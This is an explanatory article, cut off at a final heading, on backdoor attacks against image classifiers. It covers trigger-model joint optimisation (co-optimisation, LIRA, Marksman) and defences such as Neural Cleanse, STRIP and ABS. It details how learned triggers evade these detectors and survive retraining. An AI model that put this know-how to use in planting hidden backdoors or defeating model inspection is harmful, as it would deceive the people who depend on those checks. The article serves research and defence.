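# Backdoor attacks that optimise the trigger and the model together, and why checking either one alone can miss them

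## What a backdoor is and where a defender can look for it

A backdoor attack hides a second behaviour inside a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but gives the attacker's chosen output when an input carries a particular pattern. Several research groups described such attacks at about the same time in 2017, mostly for systems that classify images. The attacks are a concern because training a network takes so much computing time that many users hire a cloud service to do it or download a finished network. These users can measure the network's accuracy, but they can't easily tell from its millions of weights what else it will do.

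The attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) became the standard example of a backdoor. The researchers used a network that sorted American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop signs in the training images, relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the enlarged set. It then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck to it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a second version of the attack, they trained the network to mislabel any type of sign with the square on it, and accuracy on marked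 signs fell to 1.3%.

The yellow square is the trigger, the pattern or change to an input that activates a backdoor. The speed-limit class is the target class. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output, here 90.3%, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the network classifies correctly. A backdoored model scores well on both. A customer who tests the network on ordinary photographs measures only clean accuracy, which in this case differed by 0.7 percentage points from that of the network without a backdoor. With a flower sticker as the trigger, clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly higher than without a backdoor.

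Backdoor attacks differ from two related attacks. In an adversarial example, the attacker makes small, calculated changes to an input until the unmodified network misclassifies it. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker corrupts the network, for instance by labelling training photographs of one person with another person's name, so that it makes errors on unaltered inputs. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2020) classifies the three attacks by what the attacker changes, which is only the input in an adversarial example, only the model in poisoning, and both in a backdoor attack.

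*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples by saying that a trigger works on any image, while an adversarial change works on only one. This test is less reliable than sorting attacks by what the attacker altered. By 2017 researchers had already found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool an unmodified network on many different images. Training can also produce something very like a trigger without any attacker, which *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, by Tao, Shen and colleagues, calls a natural backdoor. If one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the network may identify anybody wearing them as that person. Sorting attacks by what was altered avoids both problems. It also shows that, unlike other attackers, someone planting a backdoor can choose how much the attack relies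 on changing the input and how much on changing the model.

### Two attackers with different powers

Some attackers can only contribute training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) addresses this case, in which an organisation trains its own model on data from sources it cannot fully trust, and somebody slips crafted samples into that data. These attackers have little control, but they can still succeed. In 2017 Xinyun Chen and colleagues planted backdoors with around 50 poisoned images, in an attack that required no knowledge of the network's architecture.

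Other attackers train the model and hand it over. In the road-sign case, Gu and colleagues allowed such a supplier to alter the training procedure in any way, and even to set the weights by hand. The supplier only has to use the architecture the customer specifies and reach an agreed accuracy on test data it has not seen. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin argue in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that editing weights directly gives a supplier more degrees of freedom than poisoning data does. The backdoor may also survive further training by the customer. When Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers of a backdoored American network on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network that had never been backdoored scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

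In joint optimisation, the attacker adjusts the trigger and the model's weights to suit each other, instead of fixing the trigger first. The full form requires an attacker who supplies the model, because the attacker has to change the weights directly and deliver exactly the weights that result. Someone who only contributes data can choose the trigger carefully, but another party's training run determines the weights.

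Early attacks did not fully optimise the trigger and the model together. The yellow square was an arbitrary choice. In another attack from 2017, which *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls neuron hijacking, the attacker picks a few neurons inside a trained network, designs a trigger that excites them strongly, and retrains part of the network so that this excitation leads to the target class. The attacker fits the trigger to the network and then the network to the trigger, but does each only once. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues), a platform for comparing attacks and defences, classes this trigger as only partly optimised because the attacker tunes its pixel values but fixes its shape and position beforehand.

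### Where to look

A defender can in principle examine the training data, the finished model or the inputs that arrive once the model is in use. The early detector by Chen and colleagues examined the data. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP* that a malicious supplier is very unlikely to ship the poisoned samples with the model, so a defender facing such a supplier can rarely examine the data. The remaining options are model inspection, which checks a trained model for a backdoor before use, and input filtering, which checks each incoming input for a trigger while the model is running.

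Most of the research has gone into these late defences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence and found that nearly 60% of the methods start after training ends. Three detectors from 2019 recur throughout the literature: Neural Cleanse and ABS, which inspect models, and STRIP, which filters inputs.

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse relies on the fact that if a small sticker sends every image to the speed-limit class, the smallest change that does so can be no larger than the sticker. For a class without a backdoor, the change would have to override the real content of each image, so it should be much larger.

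The defender therefore treats each class in turn as a suspect. For a suspected class t, an optimiser searches for two things: a pattern of colours Δ, and a mask m that sets, pixel by pixel, how far the pattern replaces the original image x. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search minimises

loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The loss is small when the network f assigns the altered images to class t. The term |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts; Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still changed class. This kind of search, for a small input change that forces one output, is trigger inversion.

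The defender now has one mask size per class and looks for a size that is suspiciously small. The anomaly index is the distance between a class's mask size and the median mask size, divided by the typical deviation. The typical deviation is the median distance across all classes, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. If the median mask covers 100 pixels and the typical deviation is 20, a class that needs only 30 pixels has an anomaly index of 3.5. Wang and colleagues flag any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2, which under a normal distribution corresponds to a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier.

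One test used a white square of 16 pixels as the trigger in a network that classifies 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The search recovered a trigger in the same place with a mask size of 14.7. All six backdoored models in the main test had an index above 3, and the clean versions were below 2. The method raised some false alarms about individual classes. In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it correctly flagged one class and wrongly flagged 23 others.

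The bound is useful only if the trigger is small. On the German traffic signs, detection failed once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image. Most classes must also be free of backdoors, or a small mask is no longer unusual, and the index became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes were affected. The standard search also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. For triggers that don't, Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which takes much more computation.

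Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, observe that inversion methods also assume the trigger is a fixed pattern in the pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change of image style. Finally, even when a small trigger exists, the optimiser has to find it. Tao and colleagues show that multiplying the mask by the pattern creates many false minima where the search can get stuck. Most later inversion methods still build on this design.

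### STRIP

STRIP requires no access to the weights. It exploits the trigger's robustness, which is also what makes the trigger useful to an attacker. Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with handwritten digits and a network that outputs "7" whenever a small square is present. They blend a clean image of an 8 in turn with images of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predictions vary with the blend. When they add the square to the 8 and repeat the blending, the network outputs 7 every time.

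The filter makes copies of each incoming image, blends each copy with a different clean image, and runs the blends through the network. For each blend, it calculates the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and one bit when it splits the probability evenly between two. The filter averages the entropies and rejects the input if the average is too low. The score measures whether each prediction stays confident and doesn't directly check that the predictions agree. Confidence and agreement go together here because blending two clean images usually leaves the network uncertain.

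The defender can set the threshold without having seen a trigger, by measuring the entropy of clean inputs and choosing a cutoff that wrongly rejects, for example, 1% of them. At that setting, STRIP missed none of the triggered German traffic signs and 1.85% of the digits with the square. It also detected a faint cartoon spread across the whole image, a kind of large trigger that Neural Cleanse tends to miss.

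STRIP relies on the trigger surviving blending and dominating the rest of the picture, for inputs of any class. Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to work only on seven of ten classes, and concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has some triggered samples to study. Because STRIP filters inputs, it also can't detect a backdoor until a triggered input arrives.

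### ABS

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) examines the neurons. Its premise is that a successful backdoor leaves at least one neuron whose activation, within a certain range, is enough to produce the target class whatever the image shows.

The defender runs the network on clean images, as few as one per class. For each neuron, ABS varies the activation while holding the rest of the layer fixed, and records how each class's score changes. A neuron that represents an ordinary feature may raise the scores of several classes together, or raise one class's score only on some images. ABS therefore takes each class's smallest increase across all the images, and ranks neurons by the gap between the largest and second-largest of these values. A neuron that strongly raises the score of only one class, and does so on every image, becomes a candidate backdoor neuron.

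A candidate neuron may still be harmless, so ABS tests it by optimising a small input pattern to drive the neuron into the suspicious range while disturbing its neighbours as little as possible. If the pattern makes the model assign other clean images to the same class, ABS treats the model as backdoored. Because the search starts from a neuron, it depends less on the trigger's size than Neural Cleanse does. Liu and colleagues also extended it to triggers that are simple photo filters.

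The evaluation of ABS covered 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. In every backdoored model, the recovered pattern changed the class of at least 77% of test images, and in most of these models it changed the class of all of them. Some clean models scored close to the backdoored ones, with patterns that worked on up to 80% of images. One such pattern resembled antlers and made the network classify other images as deer, a natural backdoor that the network had learned from unpoisoned data.

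Liu and colleagues state that they assume each target class has one trigger, the trigger works on inputs of any class, and a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's score. An attacker can violate the third assumption by spreading the effect over a group of interacting neurons. A defender could stimulate groups of neurons rather than single ones with little new programming, but would have to search a very large number of combinations.

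### Removing a backdoor

A defender may also try to disable a backdoor without first confirming that one exists. Gu and colleagues had noticed that some groups of neurons in their road-sign network were active only when the trigger was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used this observation to build a parameter-space defence, one that looks for or removes traces of a backdoor in the weights and neurons. In the pruning step, the defender runs clean images through the network, ranks neurons by average activation, and deletes the least active ones until clean accuracy begins to fall.

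Fine-tuning, the alternative, briefly continues training on clean data to try to remove the unwanted behaviour. But training on clean images barely changes neurons that those images don't activate, so the backdoor can survive intact. On the American road signs, fine-tuning alone lowered attack success only from 99% to 92%, where any wrong label counted as success. Pruning first and then fine-tuning lowered it to 29%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

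Pruning relies on the backdoor having its own neurons, but in the same paper Liu and colleagues built an attack that used the same neurons for normal and hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning can correct those shared neurons, so they recommend combining it with pruning. The combination does not suit every network, and Wang and colleagues found that it quickly damaged the accuracy of their German traffic-sign model. They preferred to paste the trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse onto training images, keep the correct labels, and train briefly on those images. Attack success on the German signs dropped from 97.4% to 0.14%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points. The same training with only clean images left attack success at 95.7%.

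## How a trigger and a model are optimised together

In the road-sign attack with the yellow square, the attacker fixed the trigger in advance and changed only the model. A more careful attacker tunes the trigger to suit a particular model, then freezes it and retrains the model to respond to it. In joint optimisation, the attacker keeps adjusting both the trigger and the model.

### A trigger tuned once

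*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the neuron-hijacking attack, which later papers call TrojanNN. It is designed for an attacker who can download a trained network but can't obtain its training data. In the main example, a face-recognition network, the attacker picks a shape for the trigger, such as the outline of a logo, and a neuron in a middle layer. The attacker then adjusts the colours inside the shape until the neuron responds strongly. In one illustration, tuning the logo raised the neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10.

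To retrain the network without the original photographs, the attacker makes substitutes by adjusting the pixels of an average face until the network confidently classifies it as one of the people it was trained to identify. The attacker then retrains the network on two copies of each substitute, one with its own label and one with the trigger added and the target's label. In the face-recognition network, the trigger worked on 95.5% of images from the original dataset after retraining, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 2.6 percentage points.

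Liu and colleagues tuned the trigger because arbitrary logos had worked badly. An arbitrary logo has only a small effect on any neuron, so retraining has to enlarge many weights before the logo makes a difference. This disturbs the network's normal behaviour. The yellow square was also arbitrary, but that attacker had the real training images and could train the whole network on them.

The choice of neuron also matters. Liu and colleagues preferred neurons with strong connections to the layer before. In one comparison, tuning raised the activation of such a neuron from 0 to 107, and the finished attack worked on 91.6% of images from the original dataset. Tuning did not change the activation of a randomly chosen neuron in the same layer, and the attack built on it worked on only 47.4%. They also tried tuning the trigger to excite the network's output for the target person directly. This left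 no later layers to retrain, so the attack relied almost entirely on the trigger and worked on 18.7% of images, compared with 100% when they used an inner neuron and retraining.

Pang and colleagues object that TrojanNN tunes the trigger and retrains the model independently. Retraining can change which neurons the trigger activates, so the trigger may no longer suit the finished network. This objection applies fully only when the attacker retrains the layers between the input and the chosen neuron. Liu and colleagues retrained only the later layers, so their trigger excited the chosen neuron as strongly as before. The trigger could still be a poor fit, because retraining changes how strongly every neuron in that layer affects the target class. A different pattern might now work better, or work equally well at a smaller size, but the attacker doesn't adjust the trigger after retraining.

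### One objective for the input and the model

Pang and colleagues' alternative is input-model co-optimisation, which treats the input and the weights as two unknowns in a single problem. In its simplest form, the attacker wants the network to assign one particular input to a chosen class. The attacker starts from the original input and the original weights, and looks for an altered input x and altered weights θ that minimise

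attack loss(x, θ) + λ · fidelity loss(x) + ν · specificity loss(θ)

The attack loss measures efficacy and is low when the altered network confidently gives the altered input the chosen class. The fidelity loss measures how far the altered input departs from the original, for instance by the largest change to any pixel. The specificity loss measures how much the altered network's behaviour changes on other inputs, for instance by the share of a reference set that it now classifies differently. The numbers λ and ν set how heavily the fidelity and specificity losses count. An attacker who expects close scrutiny of inputs can raise λ, which pushes more of the change into the network's weights, and one who expects close scrutiny of the model can raise ν.

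An attack can't succeed if the input and the model both stay unchanged, because the network will give its usual answer. Changing only the model risks errors on other inputs, and changing only the input may make it look odd.

The same problem can also have fixed limits in place of prices. The input may then depart from the original by at most ε, and the network's predictions on other inputs may change by at most δ. Familiar attacks appear as special cases:

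| Attack | Limit on the input change (ε) | Limit on the model change (δ) | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | above zero | zero | one target input |
| Poisoning | zero | above zero | one or more target inputs |
| Backdoor | above zero | above zero | one shared change sends all target inputs to one class |

Pang and colleagues treat the version with penalty weights and the version with limits as equivalent, but for neural networks this is only roughly true. Any solution to the problem with penalty weights also solves the problem with some pair of limits. The reverse can fail because a neural network's loss is not convex, so it can have many separate local minima. Some compromises between fidelity and specificity may therefore be unreachable with any choice of weights.

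For a backdoor, the attacker optimises a trigger that has to work on many images. The trigger consists of a pattern and a mask m, which combine with the original image into an altered image x′ in the same way as in Neural Cleanse. The attacker now minimises, over the pattern, the mask and the weights,

average attack loss(x′, θ) + λ · |m| + ν · specificity loss(θ)

where |m| is the total size of the mask. The first two terms are the quantity that Neural Cleanse minimises when it searches a suspect model for a trigger. Attacker and defender thus solve almost the same problem, except that the defender has to take the weights as given and the attacker can change them.

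### Taking turns

Optimising the trigger and the weights at the same time is difficult because the best choice of each depends on the other, so Pang and colleagues alternate between them. The attacker first fixes the weights and looks for a better input, which is an ordinary search for an adversarial example. The specificity loss depends only on the weights, so the attacker can ignore it here. The attacker then fixes the input and retrains the network on a mixture of normal data and copies of the altered input, which is ordinary poisoning. During retraining, the attacker can ignore the fidelity loss because it depends only on the input. In their tests on single inputs, the process usually converged in fewer than 20 rounds. For backdoors, they started from a TrojanNN trigger and improved it in the same way.

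Pang and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows why fitting the weights to the current trigger helps the attack even though the attacker replaces that trigger in the next round. Suppose that the current trigger is the best one for the current weights and has an attack loss of 0.50, and that a small change to the weights lowers its loss to 0.45. The best trigger for the new weights must have a loss of 0.45 or less, because the attacker could always keep the old one. The change to the weights is therefore a descent direction for the lowest loss that any allowed trigger can reach. The formal proof uses Danskin's theorem, which describes how the minimum or maximum of a function changes when one of its inputs changes, and requires the loss to have a nonzero slope at the current weights.

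The argument is safer here than in adversarial training, the defence where it is better known. In adversarial training, a defender repeatedly finds the altered input with the highest loss and trains the network to handle it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) applied Danskin's theorem to this process, but the first step raises the loss while the second lowers it. If two altered inputs share the highest loss, 0.50, training on one may lower its loss to 0.45 while raising the other's to 0.55, so the highest loss has risen. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts that Latorre and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2023. It doesn't arise for the backdoor attacker, because both steps lower the same loss.

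Proposition 1 assumes that the attacker has found the best trigger for the current weights, but in practice the attacker searches for a limited time and may not find it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that in adversarial training, a poor solution to the inner search can make the weight update misleading. The consequences are milder for the backdoor attacker. Each step can still lower the total, but the attacker no longer knows whether the best available trigger has improved along with the current one.

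The proof also leaves out the limit on changes to the model, and it assumes a smooth loss, although the neurons in many networks put kinks in it. Pang and colleagues argue that neither simplification matters in practice.

Optimising the trigger and the weights in turn can stop too early, even if each search is perfect. Take the function a² + b² − 3ab, which is 0 when a and b are both 0. Changing either number alone from there raises the value, so an optimiser that minimises the function one number at a time stays put. Changing both to 1 lowers the value to −1. An attack can get stuck in the same way, at a trigger and a set of weights that can't be improved by changing only one of them, although a better pair exists.

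The size of the gain from joint optimisation over a frozen trigger has to be measured, because the proposition doesn't establish it. In Pang and colleagues' tests, joint optimisation gave higher attack success at the same trigger size and transparency, and small changes to both the trigger and the model could replace a large change to one of them.

Those tests used square triggers, so the attacker still chose the shape in advance. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, which extends a 2022 paper, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) instead set the shape by computing which pixels mattered most to the network's classification and putting the trigger there. They then optimised the trigger and the model in turn. To protect clean accuracy, they alternated between retraining on mixed data and on clean data alone. When only a small share of the training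 data carried the trigger, attack success was up to 82% higher than for the comparison attacks. The method also worked on vision transformers, newer image networks that divide a picture into patches and learn how they relate.

### A different trigger for each input

An attacker can also use a neural network, called a generator, to produce triggers instead of learning a single pattern. The attacker trains the generator alongside the classifier and keeps it secret. Anyone who recovers one trigger has only one of the generator's many outputs.

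In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), Salem, Wen and colleagues built an early version. Their generator turned random noise into small patches, which they pasted onto images at varying positions. In each round of training, they updated the classifier to reduce its errors on both clean and triggered images, and updated the generator to make the triggered images more effective. The classifier assigned almost every triggered image to the target class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, its accuracy on clean images was 92.4%, the same as without a backdoor. But on handwritten digits, the generator produced nearly the same patch every time, because nothing in its objective rewarded variety.

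Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, gave the generator g the image itself, so that each image could have its own trigger. To stop the generator from settling on one pattern, they added a diversity loss. For two images x and x′, it is

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

where the double bars measure distance. The loss becomes large when two very different images receive similar triggers. They also trained the classifier to ignore borrowed triggers, by pasting the trigger for one image onto another and keeping the second image's correct label.

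The attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images in each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right on 94.7% of clean images and 88.2% of images with a borrowed trigger, so borrowed triggers still caused some errors. On German traffic signs, the figures were 99.3% and 96.8%. The models also passed Neural Cleanse. Nguyen and Tran explain that it looks for one small pattern that works on every image, and their backdoor has no such pattern.

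### LIRA

In 2021 Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA*, combined a generator of this kind with a strict limit on how visible the trigger could be. Their generator outputs faint noise g(x) for each image x, and the triggered image is

T(x) = x + g(x)

where no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. The attacker chooses the weights θ of the classifier f to minimise

α · loss(f(x), y) + β · loss(f(T*(x)), t)

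where y is the correct class, t is the attacker's chosen class, and α and β set the balance between normal and hidden behaviour. T* is the best trigger function for that particular classifier, the one that minimises loss(f(T(x)), t) while staying within the limit ε.

The problem is nested because each candidate set of weights has its own best generator, and the attacker must judge the weights by how well they work with that generator. The terms correspond closely to those of co-optimisation. The loss on clean images keeps the specificity loss down, the limit ε caps the fidelity loss, and the loss on triggered images measures efficacy.

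Solving the inner problem fully after every change to the weights would take far too long, so Doan and colleagues also update the two networks in turn. They compare this to the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images, another learns to spot them, and one gains when the other loses. The comparison is loose because both networks in LIRA lower the loss on triggered images. The conflict is inside the classifier, where adjusting to new triggers can shift the boundaries between classes and cause errors on clean images.

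If training alternates too quickly, the attack can also become easy while the classifier is still poor at its normal task, and the classifier may then improve slowly or stop improving. In LIRA's first stage, Doan and colleagues therefore train the classifier for a while on triggers from one version of the generator before switching to a newer one. This was enough for handwritten digits, which a network learns within a few passes through the data. Clean accuracy still fell short on the harder datasets, where even an ordinary classifier needs hundreds of passes, so they added a second stage in which they freeze the generator and continue to train only the classifier, on both clean and triggered images.

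LIRA first optimises the trigger generator and the model together, then trains the model in the ordinary way with the generator fixed. The nested objective requires the generator to be the best one for the model's final weights, but after the second stage it may not be. In the tests this made little difference to attack success.

Doan and colleagues compared LIRA with WaNet, an attack from earlier in 2021 whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. They tested both attacks in two settings. In the all-to-one setting, the attacker wants the model to assign every triggered image to the same class. In the all-to-all setting, the attacker wants it to assign each triggered image to the class that follows the image's true class in a numbered list. The table gives rounded percentages.

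| Dataset | LIRA, clean accuracy | WaNet, all-to-one success | LIRA, all-to-one success | WaNet, all-to-all success | LIRA, all-to-all success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 93 | 94 |
| German traffic signs | 99 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 58 | 99 | 100 | 58 | 59 |

LIRA reached 100% on all four datasets in the all-to-one setting, but WaNet was already at 98% or 99%, so there was little room to improve. In the all-to-all setting, the network has to identify an image's true class to send the image to the class after it. On Tiny ImageNet it does so for only about 58% of clean images, so the low all-to-all figures there don't mean that the triggers failed.

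The larger gain was in making the trigger harder to see. The added noise was between a thousandth and a two-hundredth of the size of the input. Doan and colleagues took 25 traffic-sign images and made a triggered copy of each. They taught 40 people how the attack works and what to look for, then asked them which of the 50 images were genuine. The participants were wrong 50.4% of the time, compared with 28.0% for WaNet and 7.4% for a visible patch.

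The participants judged 60.8% of the triggered images and 60.0% of the clean ones to be genuine, as expected if they could see no difference between them. They were wrong about more of the triggered images (60.8%) than the clean ones (40.0%) because they answered "genuine" more often than not.

LIRA also passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets, with an anomaly index below 2. On the digits and CIFAR-10, the index was even lower than for a clean model. This is limited evidence of stealth, because Neural Cleanse looks for a small trigger shared across images, while LIRA's noise differs from one image to the next and can cover the whole image. Doan and colleagues also applied STRIP, which blends each input with other images, and found that triggered inputs had about the same entropy as clean ones. They suggest that blending breaks the trigger, because the noise made for one image doesn't suit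 a mixture of two. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the network's decision also looked almost the same with and without the trigger.

Such a trigger is harder to use in practice than a yellow square, which anyone can stick on a road sign and leave there. LIRA's noise has to match each image, so the attacker needs access to the digital input to pass each image through the generator before it reaches the classifier.

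In November 2019, Pang and colleagues posted the first version of their method for learning a trigger pattern together with the model. Salem and colleagues trained a trigger generator jointly with a classifier in March 2020, and Nguyen and Tran did so in October 2020 with a generator that gives every image its own trigger. Doan and colleagues later described LIRA as, to the best of their knowledge, the first work to learn both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier, although these earlier methods had already done so. LIRA's more specific contribution was to make learned triggers nearly invisible without losing attack success or clean accuracy.

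### Choosing the target class later

In all-to-one and all-to-all attacks, the attacker decides during training which class the model will assign to each triggered image. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) removed this restriction. Its generator takes an image and a class, and produces noise that makes the backdoored model assign the image to that class. The attacker can therefore have a single model classify the same photograph of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign on one occasion and as a warning sign on another.

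Marksman's objective is similar to LIRA's, except that training covers many combinations of image and target class. It also rewards the generator for a larger trigger, as long as no pixel changes by more than the limit, whereas Pang and colleagues penalise larger triggers. The reward spreads the noise across the entire image, because without it the generator could produce small, sparse patterns.

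An attacker could try to get the same result by planting a separate fixed trigger for each class. Doan and colleagues tested this with a different visible patch per class. When 10% of the training images carried triggers, the patches worked on 49% of CIFAR-10 images but only 0.3% of Tiny ImageNet images, where the network had to learn 200 patches. Raising the share to 50% brought the success rate above 95% on every dataset but reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. With either share of triggered images, Marksman succeeded on at least 99.7% of attempts and reduced clean accuracy by at most 1 point.

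Marksman also passed Neural Cleanse, and not only because of the form of its trigger. Every class in a Marksman model is a target, so no class has to stand out from the median.

Salem and colleagues built an attack similar to Marksman in 2020, although Doan and colleagues call Marksman the first attack of its kind that can target any class. A second version of the 2020 generator took the target class as an input and produced a patch for it, which worked almost perfectly across all classes. However, its patches did not depend on the image, and they replaced part of the picture instead of blending into it.

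A learned generator can also work on classifiers it wasn't trained with. Doan and colleagues froze a trained Marksman generator, used it to make poisoned training images, and trained new classifiers on them from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the attack still worked more than 99% of the time, even when the new classifier had a different architecture. An attacker could therefore optimise the generator privately with a stand-in model, then attack someone else's training run by contributing only data.

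## Why small changes to both parts can replace a large change to one

An attacker who changes both the input and the model can often make much smaller changes than one who changes only the input or only the model. Pang and colleagues measured this advantage and divided it into two effects. In the leverage effect, the attacker holds efficacy fixed and greatly reduces either the fidelity loss or the specificity loss by slightly increasing the other. In the amplification effect, limited changes to the input and the model together reach an efficacy that neither change reaches alone.

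### Measuring the exchange

Pang and colleagues attacked classifiers for four sets of images: the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, German traffic signs, and skin lesions sorted into seven diseases. From each test set they drew 1,000 target images and gave each a random target class. They tried three attacks: changing only the image, changing only the model, and jointly optimising changes to both. An attack succeeded once the model's confidence in the target class passed a threshold, such as 0.9. They measured specificity loss on the rest of the test set.

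They rescaled both losses to run from 0 to 1. A fidelity loss of 1 is the image change the input-only attack needed to reach the threshold, and a specificity loss of 1 is the disturbance the model-only attack caused when it reached the same threshold.

On the traffic signs, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48. An attacker could therefore avoid about half of the side effects on other images by making a twentieth of the full image change. The reverse also worked on CIFAR-10, where raising the specificity loss from 0 to 0.1 cut the fidelity loss by 0.37.

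The rescaled results don't show how small the side effects were to begin with. At a threshold of 0.9, the model-only attack lowered average accuracy by 0.12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.27 on the traffic signs, 1.62 on the skin lesions and 3.83 on the ImageNet subset. Halving the loss on the traffic signs kept about 0.13 points of accuracy, which a customer testing the model would hardly notice. The improvement matters more on the ImageNet subset, or when a defender looks for signs of tampering other than lost accuracy.

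The skin lesion results show amplification most clearly. With a fidelity loss of 0.2, the input-only attack reached an average confidence of about 0.25. With a specificity loss of 0.2, the model-only attack reached about 0.4. Joint optimisation with both losses at 0.2 reached more than 0.8, which exceeds the sum of the other two.

Adding confidences is a weak baseline, however, because confidence doesn't rise in equal steps. If the model starts with a confidence of 0.01 in the target class, the odds are 1 to 99. Raising the confidence to 0.25 multiplies those odds by 33, and raising it to 0.4 instead multiplies them by 66. If the two changes multiplied the odds independently, the combined confidence would be about 0.96, so a result above 0.8 doesn't prove that the changes strengthen each other. It does show that an attacker can get a confident misclassification from a fifth of each full change,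 when a fifth of either one alone is not enough.

Pang and colleagues also report that joint optimisation reached a confidence of 1 on every dataset, while the single attacks stayed below 0.9 even when their losses were at 1. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because a loss of 1 is defined as the point where a single attack meets its threshold.

### Retraining the altered model

Pang and colleagues next tried to repair the altered models with adversarial training, using inputs that fooled each model. They then tested the repaired models on new adversarial examples, found with a standard search method called PGD, and on the images that the attacker had altered before the repair.

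The repair worked well against PGD, which succeeded less than 40% of the time on the skin lesions, even with the largest image change the researchers allowed. The prepared images still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, although their limit was 30 times smaller. Their limit was also 15 times smaller than PGD's on CIFAR-10 and four times smaller on the ImageNet subset, but it was the same on the traffic signs. Allowing the attacker a slightly larger image change left the model more accurate on ordinary images, in line with the leverage effect.

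Pang and colleagues say the attack survives adversarial retraining because of amplification, and conclude that such retraining is generally ineffective against joint optimisation. Their test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that retraining corrects errors around the images it uses and may never reach the altered region around one particular target. The attacker had not adapted the model to survive retraining, so a prepared attacker might do better.

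### A bulge in the boundary

Pang and colleagues explain leverage with a geometric argument. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Suppose the target image lies a distance h from the region of the attacker's chosen class, and the region's boundary is flat. An attacker who changes only the input moves the image a distance h to cross the boundary. An attacker who changes only the model pushes the boundary outwards until it reaches the image.

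In their model, the resulting bulge is a spherical cap, the piece cut off a ball by a flat slice. Any other image inside the cap also changes class. If images are spread evenly through this small region, the specificity loss is proportional to the cap's volume.

In joint optimisation, the attacker moves the image a fraction z of the way to the boundary, so the bulge only has to be (1 − z)h high. The new cap is the top of the old one, without a slice of thickness zh at the base. The base is the widest part of the cap, so this slice holds more than a fraction z of the volume. Pang and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 2, which concerns the ratio

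(1 − remaining specificity loss) / z

where the remaining loss is a share of what the model-only attack causes. The ratio measures the saving in specificity loss per unit of fidelity loss, and the proposition states that it is always greater than 1.

The proposition doesn't establish that the ratio is large. That depends on the number of dimensions, d. In a shallow cap, the width in each direction along the boundary is proportional to the square root of the height. When the height shrinks by a factor of 1 − z, each of the d − 1 widths shrinks by a factor of √(1 − z). The remaining specificity loss is therefore about

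(1 − z) · (1 − z)^((d−1)/2) = (1 − z)^((d+1)/2)

The table applies this formula to an attacker who makes a tenth of the full image change, so that z = 0.1.

| Dimensions (d) | Remaining specificity loss | Saving per unit of fidelity loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 56% | 4.4 |
| 50 | 7% | 9.3 |

The same calculation explains amplification. In 50 dimensions, if the attacker makes a tenth of the full image change, the model change must cover the other nine-tenths of the distance, but this causes only 7% of the specificity loss of a model-only attack. The reduction is smaller if the cap is deep. For a cap that is half a ball, a tenth of the full image change in 50 dimensions still leaves nearly half of the specificity loss.

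### How well the geometry fits

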